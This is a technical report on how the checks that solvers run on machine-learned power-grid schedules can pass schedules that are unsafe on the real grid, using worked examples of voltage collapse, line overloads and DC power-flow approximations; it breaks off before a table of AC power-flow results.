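# Gaps between what a verifier checks and what actually matters, with power grids as the main case

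## How a proposed grid schedule is checked, and what a pass means

A day ahead, the operator of each large power grid schedules which power plants will be on in each hour and roughly how much each will produce. Optimisation programs called solvers have long calculated these schedules. In recent years, researchers have trained neural networks on past schedules to propose new ones in a fraction of a second. A solver then tests each proposal, and often completes it, before anyone uses it. This report calls the neural network the *proposer* and the program that accepts or rejects its proposals the *verifier*. A pass means that the schedule meets a list of written limits in a mathematical model of the grid, but people want a schedule that is acceptable on the real grid. The difference is the *specification gap*.

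### A schedule that passes and then fails

In an invented example, a town needs 100 megawatts (MW) tomorrow evening. Two identical transmission lines link it to the rest of the country, where power is cheap, and the town has an expensive gas plant of its own. A neural network proposes a schedule that leaves the gas plant off. The solver confirms that the running plants have enough capacity to meet demand and that every plant stays within its operating limits. It also proves that no other schedule costs less, and accepts the schedule. The next evening, the voltage in the town falls to 91% of its nominal value, below the 95% minimum in the operating rules.

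The solver made no mistake in its arithmetic. It simply had no voltages to do arithmetic on.

Solvers of this kind are common in research. In *A Multi-Stage Warm-Start Deep Learning Framework for Unit Commitment*, Za'ter, Van Boven and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer neural network to propose 72-hour schedules for a simplified version of the Irish power system. Their test system puts every plant and every customer at a single point. It has no lines or voltages, so no schedule can break a line or voltage limit. Za'ter and colleagues acknowledge that the lines are missing and decline to draw conclusions about more complex networks.

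There is some evidence that the omission changes which plants a solver picks. *Scheduling Electricity Production Units to Mitigate Severe Weather Impact* (2026) reports a test on a standard 24-bus grid, in which on/off decisions from three different models stayed fixed while a solver worked out everything else under the full physical equations. The decisions from the model closest to those equations led to the lowest cost of unserved demand, while those from the model without voltages led to a higher cost.

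### Why the voltage fell

Engineers describe a grid as a set of *buses* connected by lines. A bus is a point where plants, customers and lines meet. *Active power*, measured in MW, does the useful work. *Reactive power*, measured in megavars (MVAr), flows back and forth between sources and equipment such as motors without doing net work. It matters because it largely governs local voltage and is hard to transmit over long distances.

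For a line without losses, the active power P and reactive power Q that arrive at the town are:

P = v₁v₂ sin δ / x

Q = (v₁v₂ cos δ − v₂²) / x

Here v₁ is the voltage at the far end, v₂ the voltage in the town, δ the angle between them, and x the reactance of the connection, which is roughly its resistance to change in current. A value of 1 stands for 100 MW of power or for nominal voltage. If the far end holds v₁ at 1, the two lines together have x = 0.2, and the town draws 100 MW and 30 MVAr, then v₂ is 0.91. If the gas plant is switched on at its minimum output of 40 MW and supplies the 30 MVAr locally, the lines carry only active power and v₂ rises to 0.99. So the gas plant was holding up the voltage, a service missing from the solver's accounts.

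*Optimal power flow* is the problem of choosing the output of running plants at the lowest cost within the limits of the network. *GridSFM* (Bhan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the full version. Active and reactive power must balance at every bus, each plant must stay within its limits for both, each voltage must stay between its minimum and maximum, and no line may carry more than its rating. A verifier that checked all these conditions would have rejected the schedule.

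*Unit commitment* is the earlier decision about which plants run at all. *Learning to Fix* (Fritz, Makrides and colleagues, 2026) formulates it for the same Irish system as minimising total cost, subject to Σ p_gt = L_t in every hour t, where p_gt is the output of plant g in hour t and L_t is demand. Each plant must also stay within its own feasible region, which covers minimum and maximum output, limits on how fast output can change, and the minimum time a plant must stay on or off once switched. One 72-hour instance has 19,296 yes-or-no variables and 44,327 constraints. A commercial solver took about a minute on average and more than 15 minutes on the hardest case.

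Adding a network makes the problem harder, so researchers usually simplify the network model. *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* (2026) uses a typical set of constraints, which combines the plant limits above with power balance at each bus and line limits under DC power flow, a linear approximation that fixes all voltages and drops reactive power. *Towards Systematic Generalization for Power Grid Optimization Problems* (2026) formulates unit commitment with the full AC equations instead. That version is hard to solve at scale because it combines yes-or-no decisions with curved, nonconvex constraints, as *Warm-Startable Progressive Integrality Outer-Inner Approximation for AC Unit Commitment with Conic Formulation* (2026) explains.

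A grid must also keep working when equipment fails. *Machine Learning for Expediting Security Constraint Unit Commitment Solution* (Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed, 2019) defines *security-constrained* unit commitment as unit commitment that must also satisfy the laws of power flow, the thermal limits of the lines, and the *N-1* requirement. An N-1 check tests whether the grid would stay within limits if it lost any one element on a list. Each such loss is called a *contingency*.

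Suppose each of the town's lines can carry 120 MW, and one trips while the gas plant is off. An N-1 check under DC power flow finds 100 MW on the remaining line, which is below its limit, so the schedule passes. Under the AC equations, the failure doubles x to 0.4 and no value of v₂ solves them, which indicates a voltage collapse. With the gas plant on, the voltage settles at 0.97 after the same failure.

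### From forecast to control room

A day-ahead schedule starts with a forecast of demand, wind and sun. Zheng (2025), in *AI in Grid Operations and Planning*, reports that ISO New England, the grid operator for six north-eastern US states, has used neural networks for over 20 years to forecast demand up to seven days ahead. Its target error is 1.8% for most of the year and 2.6% in summer. The solver takes the forecast as given, so any remaining error carries through to every later step.

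Next comes the proposal, if there is a proposer, and then the solver. *HIPPO* (2019), a presentation on a faster solver for the day-ahead problem, lists the parts of this stage: the balance of generation and load, the plants' operating requirements, reserves, security constraints and a *simultaneous feasibility test*, which checks whether the network can carry all the scheduled flows together. The solver and the network test depend on each other. Engineers at the New York grid operator describe, in an abstract published by the US federal energy regulator (FERC, 2025), how a network security analysis generates constraints for the unit commitment model and how they screen out redundant ones to save time.

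Engineers can then run a power-flow study with the full AC equations. If it finds a violation, they adjust the schedule and run the study again. *Alternating Methods for Large-Scale AC Optimal Power Flow with Unit Commitment* (2025) describes this kind of iteration as the practical way to get from a DC solution to one that works under AC. It also notes that operators may have to update commitments every few minutes, which leaves little time for repeated repairs. In the town's case, one study of the right hour would have found the 91%.

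The operator comes last and can override all the earlier steps. The New York operator is developing a tool to help staff commit extra slow-starting plants, or shift existing commitments, when conditions change after the day-ahead market has closed, according to FERC's conference programme (2026).

### Three jobs for the learned part

A proposer can give a unit commitment solver a starting point, and a good one shortens the solver's search. The transformer of Za'ter and colleagues got about 98% of on/off decisions right, but only 31.6% of its complete schedules were feasible. Each schedule covers 51 plants over three days, and a single plant that restarts too soon makes the whole schedule infeasible. Hand-written repair rules raised the share of feasible schedules to 100%. When a solver started from the repaired schedules, the whole pipeline took about 5% of the time the solver needed alone.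 The solver can still change any decision in the starting schedule, so the check is as strong as it would be without the proposer.

A proposer can also shrink the problem. Fritz and colleagues fix the on/off decisions that a learned classifier predicts with high confidence and leave the rest to the solver. On average, their main version fixed 79% of the yes-or-no variables and ran 20.8 times faster than the full problem. It produced feasible schedules in 99.81% of test cases, at costs averaging within 0.48% of a proven lower bound. The approach won a contest run by the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), an industry research body; the entry by Za'ter and colleagues came fourth among 123 teams. The solver cannot overturn a decision that the proposer has fixed, so a schedule it accepts as optimal may be optimal only among schedules that share those fixed decisions.

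The proposer can also supply the final answer. GridSFM, built by Bhan and colleagues, is a neural network with 15 million parameters that estimates solutions to AC optimal power flow. Across the 54 grids in its training set, its cost error averaged 2.45% under operating conditions held out from training. Bhan and colleagues suggest using its output directly for quick screening and planning studies, where exact feasibility is unnecessary. No verifier then checks the output unless the user adds one. For stricter uses, they suggest giving the output to a solver as a starting point, which cut the solver's iterations about 7.5-fold on a Texas test grid.

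Operators' own reports suggest that little of this has reached control rooms. Zheng calls demand forecasting the most successful use of machine learning in grid operations and also describes tools for predicting storm outages and searching internal documents, but does not mention learned unit commitment. Khan (2026), in *First GridAdvance Summit Explores Applying AI to the RTO*, reports that an AI tool already helps review applications from new power plants at PJM, which runs the grid for all or part of 13 US states. Khan rules out autonomous operation, however, and calls the operator's discretion "more important than ever". *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), from the Texas operator ERCOT, likewise describes decision support, with recommendations going to a human.

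Machine learning for unit commitment itself is further from routine use. Argonne National Laboratory's *Artificial intelligence for improved grid operations and planning* describes a method that solves the security-constrained problem about 12 times faster. An early version was tested successfully at MISO, the operator for much of the central United States. The programme from FERC lists research at the equipment maker GE Vernova on learning which constraints a solver can drop, which cut solving time by as much as 87%. When EPRI (2026) presented its contest, it treated whether AI could make such models more efficient and still accurate as an open research question.

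Cost savings may speed the adoption of AI. Larson (2026), in *NextEra, Santee Cooper Point to Real Dollar Savings From AI Deployments*, reports $20 million in savings from AI-assisted dispatch optimisation, which is closer to the proposer's work than forecasting is. But Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, finds that uneven or unauditable outputs are holding back wider use. RTO Insider's *MISO Usage, Outages Up in Fall 2025* reports that MISO concluded its machine-learning risk predictor needed work after six missed calls.

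### What a pass leaves open

The clearest account of what a verifier can and cannot establish comes from software engineering. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, consider AI agents that write code and revise it until some evaluator accepts it. They write acceptance as

E(P, R, M) = pass

The evaluator E tests an implementation P against requirements R under a model M of the environment. The intent I of the responsible people and the real world W also matter, but they are not in the formula. All six apply to the grid.

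| Term | On the grid |
|---|---|
| Implementation, P | The proposed schedule |
| Requirements, R | The written limits on plants, lines, reserves and listed contingencies |
| Model, M | The solver's equations, equipment data and forecasts |
| Evaluator, E | The solver or power-flow program |
| Intent, I | What operators, regulators and customers would accept on reflection |
| World, W | The physical grid tomorrow, with its weather, ageing equipment and staff |

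The *requirement gap* is the difference between R and I. The *model gap* is the difference between M and W. An *evaluation gap* arises when E passes a schedule that breaks R even inside M. For example, a solver has an evaluation gap if it skips some of the listed contingencies to save time and so misses an overload that its own model would have revealed. For fixed R and M, a sound proof can close the evaluation gap, but it doesn't change the other two because I and W are not among its inputs.

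Both external gaps let the town's schedule through, and repairing only one would not have stopped it. If an engineer added a voltage floor of 95% to the solver's written limits but kept the single-point model, the new limit would have no voltage variable to apply to. If the engineer instead installed the full AC equations but left out the floor, the solver would compute a voltage of 91% and still pass the schedule. Krentsel and colleagues note that, in general, narrowing one gap need not narrow the other.

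Krentsel and colleagues think that nobody, however careful, can generally certify that both gaps are closed for good in an open, changing system. People often recognise unacceptable behaviour only when they see it, so they cannot write all of it down beforehand. Certifying the model would require showing that M omits nothing important, which no amount of reasoning inside M can do. The same problem applies to any larger model.

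Both gaps can sometimes be closed. If an 8-bit adder only has to give the correct sum for every pair of inputs, R can state the whole intent and M can contain every case. Both gaps return if heat or timing also matters. A grid differs from an adder because its equipment and weather change between when a schedule is accepted and when it takes effect.

### The accepted set and the safe set

The verifier accepts a set of schedules, A, which partly overlaps with S, the set of schedules that would be acceptable on the real grid.

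| | In S: acceptable in reality | Outside S: unacceptable in reality |
|---|---|---|
| **In A: verifier accepts** | Correct acceptance | False acceptance |
| **Outside A: verifier rejects** | False rejection | Correct rejection |

The town's evening schedule is a *false acceptance* because it lies in A but outside S. A false acceptance may cause no trouble, since a later power-flow study may catch it or the dangerous condition may never arise. Trouble can also occur without a false acceptance. For example, a schedule can be acceptable when the solver passes it but become unacceptable at noon because a plant has broken down.

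A verifier can also reject a safe schedule, an error that gets less attention because nothing visibly breaks. Suppose that, after the bad evening, a cautious engineer adds a rule that the gas plant must run in every hour. At three in the morning the town draws only 25 MW and 7.5 MVAr. Without the gas plant, its voltage would be 98% of nominal, and 96% after the loss of one line. A schedule that switches the plant off overnight would therefore be safe, but the verifier now rejects it, and the town pays for fuel it does not need. The same problem occurs in software. Krentsel and colleagues cite an audit of a well-known coding benchmark that removed tasks whose tests rejected valid fixes. Tightening a crude rule usually reduces one error by increasing the other. Reducing both requires A to match S more closely, which takes better requirements and a better model.

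Solvers can also prove that a schedule is optimal to within a tolerance. Fritz and colleagues measure the *optimality gap* as (C − D)/C, where C is the cost of the schedule and D is a lower bound that no schedule in the model can beat. A gap of zero proves that the schedule is the cheapest member of A. Whether it is also a member of S depends on which schedules each set contains, and comparing costs within A doesn't change that.

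The contest results show how easily a schedule that is good within the model can be mistaken for one that is good in general. In about 20% of test cases, the full pipeline of Za'ter and colleagues found a cheaper schedule than the solver had found alone, which was possible because both runs stopped at a gap tolerance of 0.25% and so left a little room for improvement. The gain is real, but the costs are those of a model grid with no lines. In the invented town, a solver left to run until its gap reached zero would still switch the gas plant off.

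## When learning shortens the problem that the solver checks

Solvers finish sooner on shorter problems. A learned model can shorten unit commitment by deleting limits that it predicts will not matter, or by settling some on/off decisions before the solver starts. Either way, the solver's proof of optimality applies to the shortened problem. Deleting limits can open an evaluation gap, where a schedule passes even though it breaks a limit written in the verifier's own model. Settling decisions opens no such gap as long as the solver keeps every limit, but the schedule may cost more, or the solver may fail to find one.

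### A proven optimum that overloads a line

Line limits are the obvious constraints to delete because there are so many of them. A grid that must survive the loss of any one line needs a limit for every line after every possible loss. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi (2026), in *When Does Learned Constraint Selection Pay in Security-Constrained Optimisation?*, count about 23 million constraints for a 2,000-bus network. The cheapest schedule satisfies most of them with a margin.

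Take three buses joined in a triangle by three identical lines, each with a limit of 80 MW. A plant at bus 1 produces power for $20 per MWh and a plant at bus 2 for $50. Customers at bus 3 draw 150 MW. Under DC power flow, each plant's output divides between its two routes to bus 3 in inverse proportion to their reactance. The direct route is one line long and the detour is two, so two-thirds takes the direct line. If the plants produce p₁ and p₂, the flows are:

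Line 1–3: (2p₁ + p₂)/3

Line 2–3: (p₁ + 2p₂)/3

Line 1–2: (p₁ − p₂)/3

Suppose a predictor trained on milder days, when line 1–3 never reached its limit, deletes that limit from the problem. The solver runs the cheap plant at 150 MW for $3,000 an hour and proves that nothing costs less. Line 1–3 then carries 100 MW, a quarter more than its limit. If the limit had stayed in, the solver would have held the cheap plant to 90 MW and taken 60 MW from the other plant, for $4,800 an hour.

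Deleting limits is a *relaxation*. If X is the set of schedules that meet every limit and X_E is the set that meet the limits kept, then X ⊆ X_E. X_E may also contain schedules that violate a deleted limit, so passing the reduced check does not prove that a schedule meets the deleted limits.

Such errors are uncommon but not negligible. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi trained neural networks to predict which limits would bind, meaning which ones the solution would reach exactly. The reduced problem's solution broke at least one constraint in 2.7% to 4.1% of 3,000 unseen cases from a 118-bus grid, depending on the training method, and in 4.6% of cases from a 500-bus grid.

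### Which limits can safely go

Some limits can be deleted safely. On the triangle, line 1–2 carries at most 50 MW however the plants share the load, so its 80 MW limit is provably redundant. *Cost-driven Screening of Network Constraints for the Unit Commitment Problem* (2021) contrasts this kind of screening with purely learned methods, which can mistake a needed limit for a redundant one and leave a problem no longer equivalent to the original.

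It is harder to judge whether a limit can be deleted when it merely has slack at the best schedule. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi prove that, under certain conditions, the problem has the same single answer without it. The main conditions are that the solver keeps every limit that binds at the best schedule and that costs are strictly convex, so each extra megawatt from a plant costs more than the last.

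Without strict convexity, different solutions can tie for the lowest cost. If both plants on the triangle cost $20, an even split of 75 MW each puts at most 75 MW on any line, so no limit binds. But running one plant at 150 MW costs the same, and a solver without the line limits may return that instead, even if it overloads a line. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi add a small quadratic term to the costs to rule out such ties.

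The result also fails when plants can be switched on or off, because on/off decisions make the problem nonconvex. At the original prices, if the plant at bus 2 must produce at least 75 MW whenever it is on, the cheapest safe schedule runs both plants at 75 MW. Line 1–3 then carries 75 MW, which is 5 MW below its limit, so a predictor that keeps only binding limits would drop this one. Without that limit, the solver would switch off the more expensive plant and overload the line. So in unit commitment, a predictor can identify every binding limit correctly and still drop one that the solver needs.

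### Testing the answer against every limit

The repair is to test the reduced problem's answer against the full list. Xavier, Qiu and Ahmed (2019), in *Learning to Solve Large-Scale Security-Constrained Unit Commitment Problems*, use this loop:

1. Solve the problem with only the line limits that the predictor recommends.
2. Calculate the flow on every line in every hour, both in normal operation and after each listed line failure.
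3. If every flow is within its limit, return the schedule.
4. Otherwise, restore the worst violated limits, up to 15 for each hour, and solve again.

In the triangle network, the check finds 100 MW on line 1–3 and restores that line's limit. The next solution puts 80, 70 and 10 MW on the three lines, and the loop stops.

The final schedule meets every original limit, so it lies in X. It is also the cheapest schedule in X_E, and since X_E contains all of X, nothing in X can be cheaper. Similarly, if the solver proves only that the schedule is within some tolerance of the optimum over X_E, it is within the same tolerance of the optimum over X. There are finitely many limits and each round restores at least one, so the loop must end if each solve does. A bad predictor can therefore add solving time without making the answer worse. These guarantees hold only within the model, because the check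 in step 2 uses DC flows and covers only the failures on the list.

Each extra round requires another full unit commitment solve. Xavier and colleagues tested the loop on nine European grids with between 1,888 and 6,515 buses. Starting with no line limits, it took an average of 4.9 rounds and 227 seconds. Starting with limits predicted from similar past cases, it took 1.02 rounds and 80 seconds. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi found that restoring violated limits on the 118-bus grid added no measurable time. Based on these results, skipping the recheck would save little time.

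Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi also ask whether the learning was needed. For comparison, they use a method that makes no predictions and keeps every limit that was binding in any training case. On the 118-bus grid, this fixed list had nine limits and produced no violations in 3,000 tests. On the 500-bus grid, it took 2.22 milliseconds, compared with 2.15 milliseconds for the learned selector and about 173 seconds for the full problem. Most of the published speed-up therefore comes from solving a smaller problem, regardless of how the limits are chosen.

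A fixed list can still fail when the grid changes. Operators take equipment out for maintenance every week, and each outage redirects power. Across 221 versions of the 118-bus grid, each with one component missing, the list grew to 57 limits and was still growing. A list of every limit observed in one group of versions lacked a needed limit in 16.9% of new versions. At 2,000 buses there were no such misses, so the problem may be confined to small, densely connected grids, and a recheck would catch the missing limits there.

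Under the benchmark's ratings, almost no case on the two smaller grids in these tests could survive every single-line failure. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi therefore followed a convention in the field and let lines carry 50% more than those ratings after a failure. Passing a recheck against these higher limits is weak evidence of safety for an operator whose lines have no such margin.

### Fixing decisions, and merely suggesting them

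Fixing on/off decisions is a *restriction*. The solver searches a set X_F inside X, so any schedule it finds meets every limit in the full problem. If a predictor fixes the expensive plant as off while the triangle's customers draw 150 MW, the solver reports that no schedule exists, so the failure is at least easy to see.

Overspending is harder to notice. At night, when demand is 90 MW, the cheap plant can serve it alone for $1,800 an hour. If the predictor has fixed the other plant on, with a minimum output of 30 MW, the solver returns a schedule costing $2,700 an hour. It correctly reports this schedule as optimal among those that keep the other plant on. Detecting the waste requires a lower bound on cost from the full problem.

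The predictor doesn't need information about the grid's limits, because the solver still enforces them. *Structure-Aware Commitment Reduction for Network-Constrained Unit Commitment with Solver-Preserving Guarantees* uses a large language model to choose which decisions to fix. The model receives plant data and forecast demand, but no data on lines, reserves or how fast plants can change output. The solver ran up to 6.7 times faster, with costs within 0.3% of the full problem's.

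A warm start on its own is the safest use of a learned model because it neither deletes limits nor fixes decisions, but it often saves less time. Xavier and colleagues got a 4.3-fold speed-up by combining predicted limits, the recheck and a warm start, and they kept the guarantee of optimality. Replacing the warm start with fixed decisions raised the speed-up to 10.2-fold. This removed the guarantee, though they saw no loss of quality in their tests. That result depended on discarding unreliable classifiers. When they used the classifiers without testing them first, 76% of cases had no feasible schedule left.

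### Freedom within the tolerance

Solvers usually stop once the optimality gap is within a set tolerance, before it reaches zero. Xavier and colleagues note that a tolerance of 0.1% leaves many acceptable schedules that differ in some of the on/off decisions for plants.

A warm start can influence which schedule the solver returns. *Reinforcement Learning and Mixed-Integer Programming for Power Plant Scheduling* (2022) reports that eight different starting schedules led a solver to eight different final schedules with similarly low optimality gaps. When the study measured cost under uncertainty more accurately, some schedules with larger gaps were cheaper than others with smaller ones.

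In the invented town, where the gas plant holds up the voltage, this freedom could determine whether the plant runs that evening. Suppose the whole system costs $1 million a day to run and the gas plant adds $2,000. At a tolerance of 0.25%, or $2,500, the solver may accept a schedule with the plant on or one with it off. Its model doesn't include voltages, so nothing in it favors the safe schedule, and the lower cost slightly favors the unsafe one.

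### What the 2026 experiments checked

Three studies used the simplified Irish system from EPRI's contest. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi ran a fourth experiment on grids with lines.

| Study | What learning supplied | What the final check covered | What the test system left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Za'ter and colleagues | A starting schedule and some fixed decisions | Demand, output and ramp limits, minimum times on and off | Lines, voltages, line failures, forecast errors |
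| Fritz and colleagues | Fixed decisions | The same, with unserved demand allowed at a penalty | The same |
| Pramita and O'Sullivan | A starting schedule or fixed "off" decisions | The same, with unserved demand allowed at a penalty, but without most shutdown limits | The same, plus hydro plants and storage |
| Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi | All on/off decisions, before repair | Demand, plant capacity, DC line limits before and after single line failures | Voltages, reactive power, minimum plant outputs |

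Za'ter and colleagues ran 500 cases with different stages of their pipeline switched on. Using the transformer's raw schedules as a warm start raised the feasible share from 31.6% to 77.6%, and also holding its most confident decisions fixed raised it to 98.6%. Only the hand-written repair rules brought it to 100%, with or without a solver afterwards. These rules lengthen runs that are too short, switch on cheap plants until there is enough capacity, and then trim the surplus.

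The two middle figures are odd, because a warm start leaves the problem unchanged, so a solver that runs to the end should find a feasible schedule whenever one exists. Fixing decisions cannot create feasible schedules that the full problem lacks. The paper does not explain the rise from 77.6% to 98.6%, which probably reflects where the solver stopped or how the software handled a bad starting point.

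Fritz and colleagues fix a decision only when the estimated probability that a plant should run is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. They tune both thresholds for each plant so that every case in a validation set still has a schedule within 1% of the best cost. On new cases, the worst gap was 6.63%. The rare infeasible cases all violated limits on the minimum time a plant must stay on or off.

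The formulation lets the solver leave demand unserved at a high penalty price, so a schedule can count as feasible even if customers lose power. One of their comparison methods forced every decision at a probability threshold of 50% and gave a feasible schedule in only 58 of 525 cases. Another used thresholds of 10% and 90% for all plants and gave one in every case, but its worst gap was 96%, which means a cost about 25 times the lower bound. Fuel alone could hardly account for that, so the likeliest explanation is unserved demand.

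Pramita and O'Sullivan (2026), in *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark*, set that price at $12,533 per MWh. They trained a neural network to imitate a solver's schedules, then improved it by reinforcement learning (trial and error scored on cost). Using its output as a warm start made the solver only about 1.1 times faster, because most of the time went into proving the bound. Fixing the plants that it predicted with high confidence should stay off made the solver 3.8 to 8.5 times faster, with costs averaging 0.10% to 0.25% above the best known and 5.5% above in the worst case. A network trained by imitation alone made the solver 5.7 times faster, with costs averaging 0.23% above the best known, but its worst case was 27.9% above, so the average alone would have been a poor guide to safety.

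Pramita and O'Sullivan also omit most of the benchmark's limits on how much power a plant may be producing when it shuts down. These limits would bind for 12 of the 51 plants. Enforcing them changes the optimal cost by less than 0.3% on average, but some schedules that passed without them would need adjusting.

Whether a schedule counts as feasible also depends on the program that sets the plants' outputs after the on/off decisions. Pramita and O'Sullivan gave the solver's own schedules for 100 cases to three such programs. One that looked four hours ahead found feasible outputs in all 100 cases, and one that worked an hour at a time did so in 80. A cruder one, which shared out the load in proportion to spare capacity and rounded the outputs, found none. The on/off decisions were identical, so the second and third programs rejected schedules that could have worked.

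Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi's experiment is the only one of the four in which a schedule could overload a line. Their network predicts every on/off decision, and a repair step switches on the cheapest spare plants in any hour when the schedule would break a line limit or fall short of demand. Before repair, the schedules were infeasible on 95% of test days for the 118-bus grid and on all test days for the 500-bus grid. After repair, every schedule was feasible. The repaired schedules cost 2.9% more than the solver's on the 118-bus grid and 0.2% more on the 500-bus grid, and the pipeline ran 161 and 16 times faster than the solver. However, those line limits come from DC power flow. Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi also ran a companion test with the full AC equations, in which a predictor trained on DC solutions missed too many of the limits that matter under AC.

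## What the DC power-flow approximation leaves out

The line limits in Kazemi and Kazemtabrizi's experiment came from DC power flow, as do the network limits in most unit commitment models. Despite its name, DC power flow describes ordinary alternating-current grids. It simplifies the AC equations in four ways, and each simplification removes something that a verifier could otherwise have checked.

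### Four assumptions, one at a time

A line with resistance r and reactance x joins bus 1 to bus 2. The voltages at its ends are v₁ and v₂, and the angle between them is δ. The active and reactive power entering the line at bus 1 are:

P₁₂ = g(v₁² − v₁v₂ cos δ) + b v₁v₂ sin δ

Q₁₂ = b(v₁² − v₁v₂ cos δ) − g v₁v₂ sin δ

Here g = r/(r² + x²) and b = x/(r² + x²).

DC power flow sets the resistance r to zero because it is much smaller than the reactance x on high-voltage lines. This makes g zero and b equal to 1/x, so P₁₂ = v₁v₂ sin δ / x, and all the active power that enters the line leaves it. The check therefore omits line losses and can't test whether any plant has enough spare capacity to cover them. Zhao, Tanneau and Van Hentenryck (2021), in *A Linear Outer Approximation of Line Losses*, put these losses at about 1,300 MW for the French transmission grid, roughly the output of a large nuclear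 reactor.

The DC approximation also replaces the sine of the angle δ between two buses with δ itself. Baker (2019), in *Solutions of DC OPF are Never AC Feasible*, notes that this angle usually stays below 30 degrees, a range in which sin δ is within 5% of δ in radians. The approximate flow, v₁v₂δ/x, has no maximum, whereas the actual flow on a lossless line can't exceed v₁v₂/x because a sine never exceeds 1.

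Operators try to keep voltages close to nominal, so DC power flow sets v₁ and v₂ to 1, which leaves P₁₂ = δ/x. Because the voltages are fixed at 1, the check no longer tests whether they stay within the permitted range.

Finally, with both voltages at 1 and cos δ rounded to 1, the formula for the reactive power Q₁₂ gives zero, so the model discards the whole reactive balance, including customers' reactive demand and the plants' reactive limits. The model also weakens the heat limit on each line. A line heats up according to its current, which is √(P² + Q²)/v, but the DC check compares only P with the limit.

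All four assumptions are justified under normal operating conditions, as *Algorithms for Optimal AC Power Flow in the Presence of Renewable Sources* (Chamanbaz, Dabbene and Lagoa, 2018) notes. But a verifier is supposed to find out whether conditions will be normal, and a check that assumes every voltage is 1 cannot detect that one of them is 0.88.

### Four loads on one line

In this example, a lossless line has reactance X = 0.25 and a limit of 1.6. All quantities are *per unit*, the scale used for the town, where 1 means 100 MW or nominal voltage. A plant at the far end holds the voltage there at 1.0. Customers at the near end draw active power P and reactive power Q = P/3. If the plant is large enough, the DC check only tests whether P is at most 1.6.

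With the customers' voltage written as V, the AC equations for the town's lines become P = V sin δ / X and Q = (V cos δ − V²)/X. Isolating the sine and cosine, then squaring and adding, eliminates the angle:

V⁴ + (2QX − 1)V² + X²(P² + Q²) = 0

This is a quadratic in V². It usually has two positive solutions, and grids operate at the higher one. For a load of 0.9, the equation is V⁴ − 0.85V² + 0.05625 = 0, and the higher solution is V² = 0.778, which gives V = 0.88.

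| Active load | Share of line limit under DC | DC check | Voltage at the customers' end | Reactive power the far plant must supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19% | Pass | 0.97 | 0.13 |
| 0.9 | 56% | Pass | 0.88 | 0.59 |
| 1.2 | 75% | Pass | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| 1.5 | 94% | Pass | No solution | No solution |

If the operating rules require a voltage of at least 0.95, the load becomes unacceptable at about 0.48, less than a third of the line's limit. Above a load of 1.44, the equation has no real solution, so no steady voltage can deliver the power. Customers often draw less power as the voltage drops, so a real grid might settle at a low voltage instead. Steady-state equations don't describe how it would get there, which depends on the grid's stability.

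The DC results show no sign of a problem. At a load of 1.5, the DC angle is 0.375 radians (about 21 degrees), well within the range where the small-angle assumption works, and the flow on the line is 6% below its limit.

The trouble comes from reactive power, shown in the last column of the table. At a load of 1.2, the far plant must send 1.02 of reactive power for 0.4 to arrive, because the line absorbs the other 0.62. The plant may not be able to produce that much, and the DC check can't detect this because it includes no limit on reactive power.

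### Is a DC solution ever feasible?

Baker argues that no solution to DC optimal power flow satisfies the AC equations. If so, every schedule that passes a DC check is wrong in some respect.

Summing the DC power balance over all buses counts every flow twice with opposite signs, so the flows cancel and total generation equals total demand. On a real grid, where power flows through lines with resistance, generation must exceed demand by the amount of the losses. No set of plant outputs can meet both requirements, so the DC-feasible and AC-feasible sets have no member in common.

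This is correct, but it proves less than the title suggests. Operators don't expect the scheduled outputs to match demand exactly. They leave one or more balancing plants to cover the difference, so a schedule with a modest shortfall can fail Baker's test and still be safe in practice if those plants have spare capacity. The test can also miss a dangerous schedule, because the argument doesn't apply to the lossless line above. There, the DC output of 0.3 is exactly right under AC, but the output of 1.5 leads to collapse.

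Baker sees the first difficulty and offers a second proof, in which a balancing plant has already covered the losses. The proof takes the DC solution's angles, sets all voltages to 1, and puts them into the AC balance at a bus i:

Σ (G_im cos θ_im + B_im sin θ_im) = Σ B_im θ_im

The sums run over all buses m. G_im and B_im are the real and imaginary parts of the entries in the *admittance matrix*, which records how the buses connect, and θ_im is the angle between buses i and m. For small angles, the terms in B cancel, leaving Σ G_im = 0. Baker says this is impossible because every G_im is positive.

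But the entries are not all positive. *Optimally Linearizing Power Flow Equations for Improved Power System Dispatch* (2025) builds the matrix from the line impedances in the usual way, which makes each off-diagonal conductance the negative of the corresponding line's conductance. For two buses joined by a line of conductance g, the rows are (g, −g) and (−g, g). Each row sums to zero, as does each row for a larger grid if no equipment leaks active power to ground. Reversing every sign, which would fit the way Baker writes the balance, makes the diagonal entries negative, but the rows still sum to zero. The small-angle version of the proof therefore doesn't reach a contradiction. This is expected, because DC power flow is derived from the AC active-power balance by assuming small angles and voltages of 1.

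Baker also gives a version without the small-angle assumption, but it relies on the same signs. For negative angles, Baker also differentiates both sides of an equation that would only have to hold at a single point, which is invalid.

We can still prove most of the conclusion by looking at the bus with the lowest angle. No line carries power away from it. With voltages of 1 at both ends, a line whose ends differ by an angle δ delivers b sin δ − g(1 − cos δ), compared with bδ in the DC solution. Since sin δ is smaller than δ and the second term only subtracts, every line that brings in power delivers less than in the DC solution, so power doesn't balance at that bus.

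The exception is a balancing plant at that same bus, which could make up the shortfall. On a single line with such a plant at the receiving end, the two models agree exactly at one angle, about 3r/x radians, provided that the DC model uses the same b. No operator could use this coincidence, but it means "never" is slightly too strong.

DC outputs still fall short of what a grid with losses needs, and DC voltages and angles almost never describe a state the grid could be in. But operators send plants their outputs without trying to impose those voltages and angles, and physics determines the grid's actual state. In *Towards AC Feasibility of DCOPF Dispatch*, Boateng, Bent and colleagues accept Baker's theorem and ask a more useful question, which no proof can settle: how often does a DC schedule lead to an acceptable operating point after ordinary corrections?

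### What an AC power flow finds afterwards

Zhao and colleagues solved DC optimal power flow on ten large grids and gave the resulting outputs to an AC power-flow program. The program used a single balancing plant. It kept the plants within their reactive limits where possible but did not enforce voltage or line limits, so any violation of those would show up in the result. The table gives their figures for the 6,705-bus French grid. The last column is for a DC model corrected for losses.

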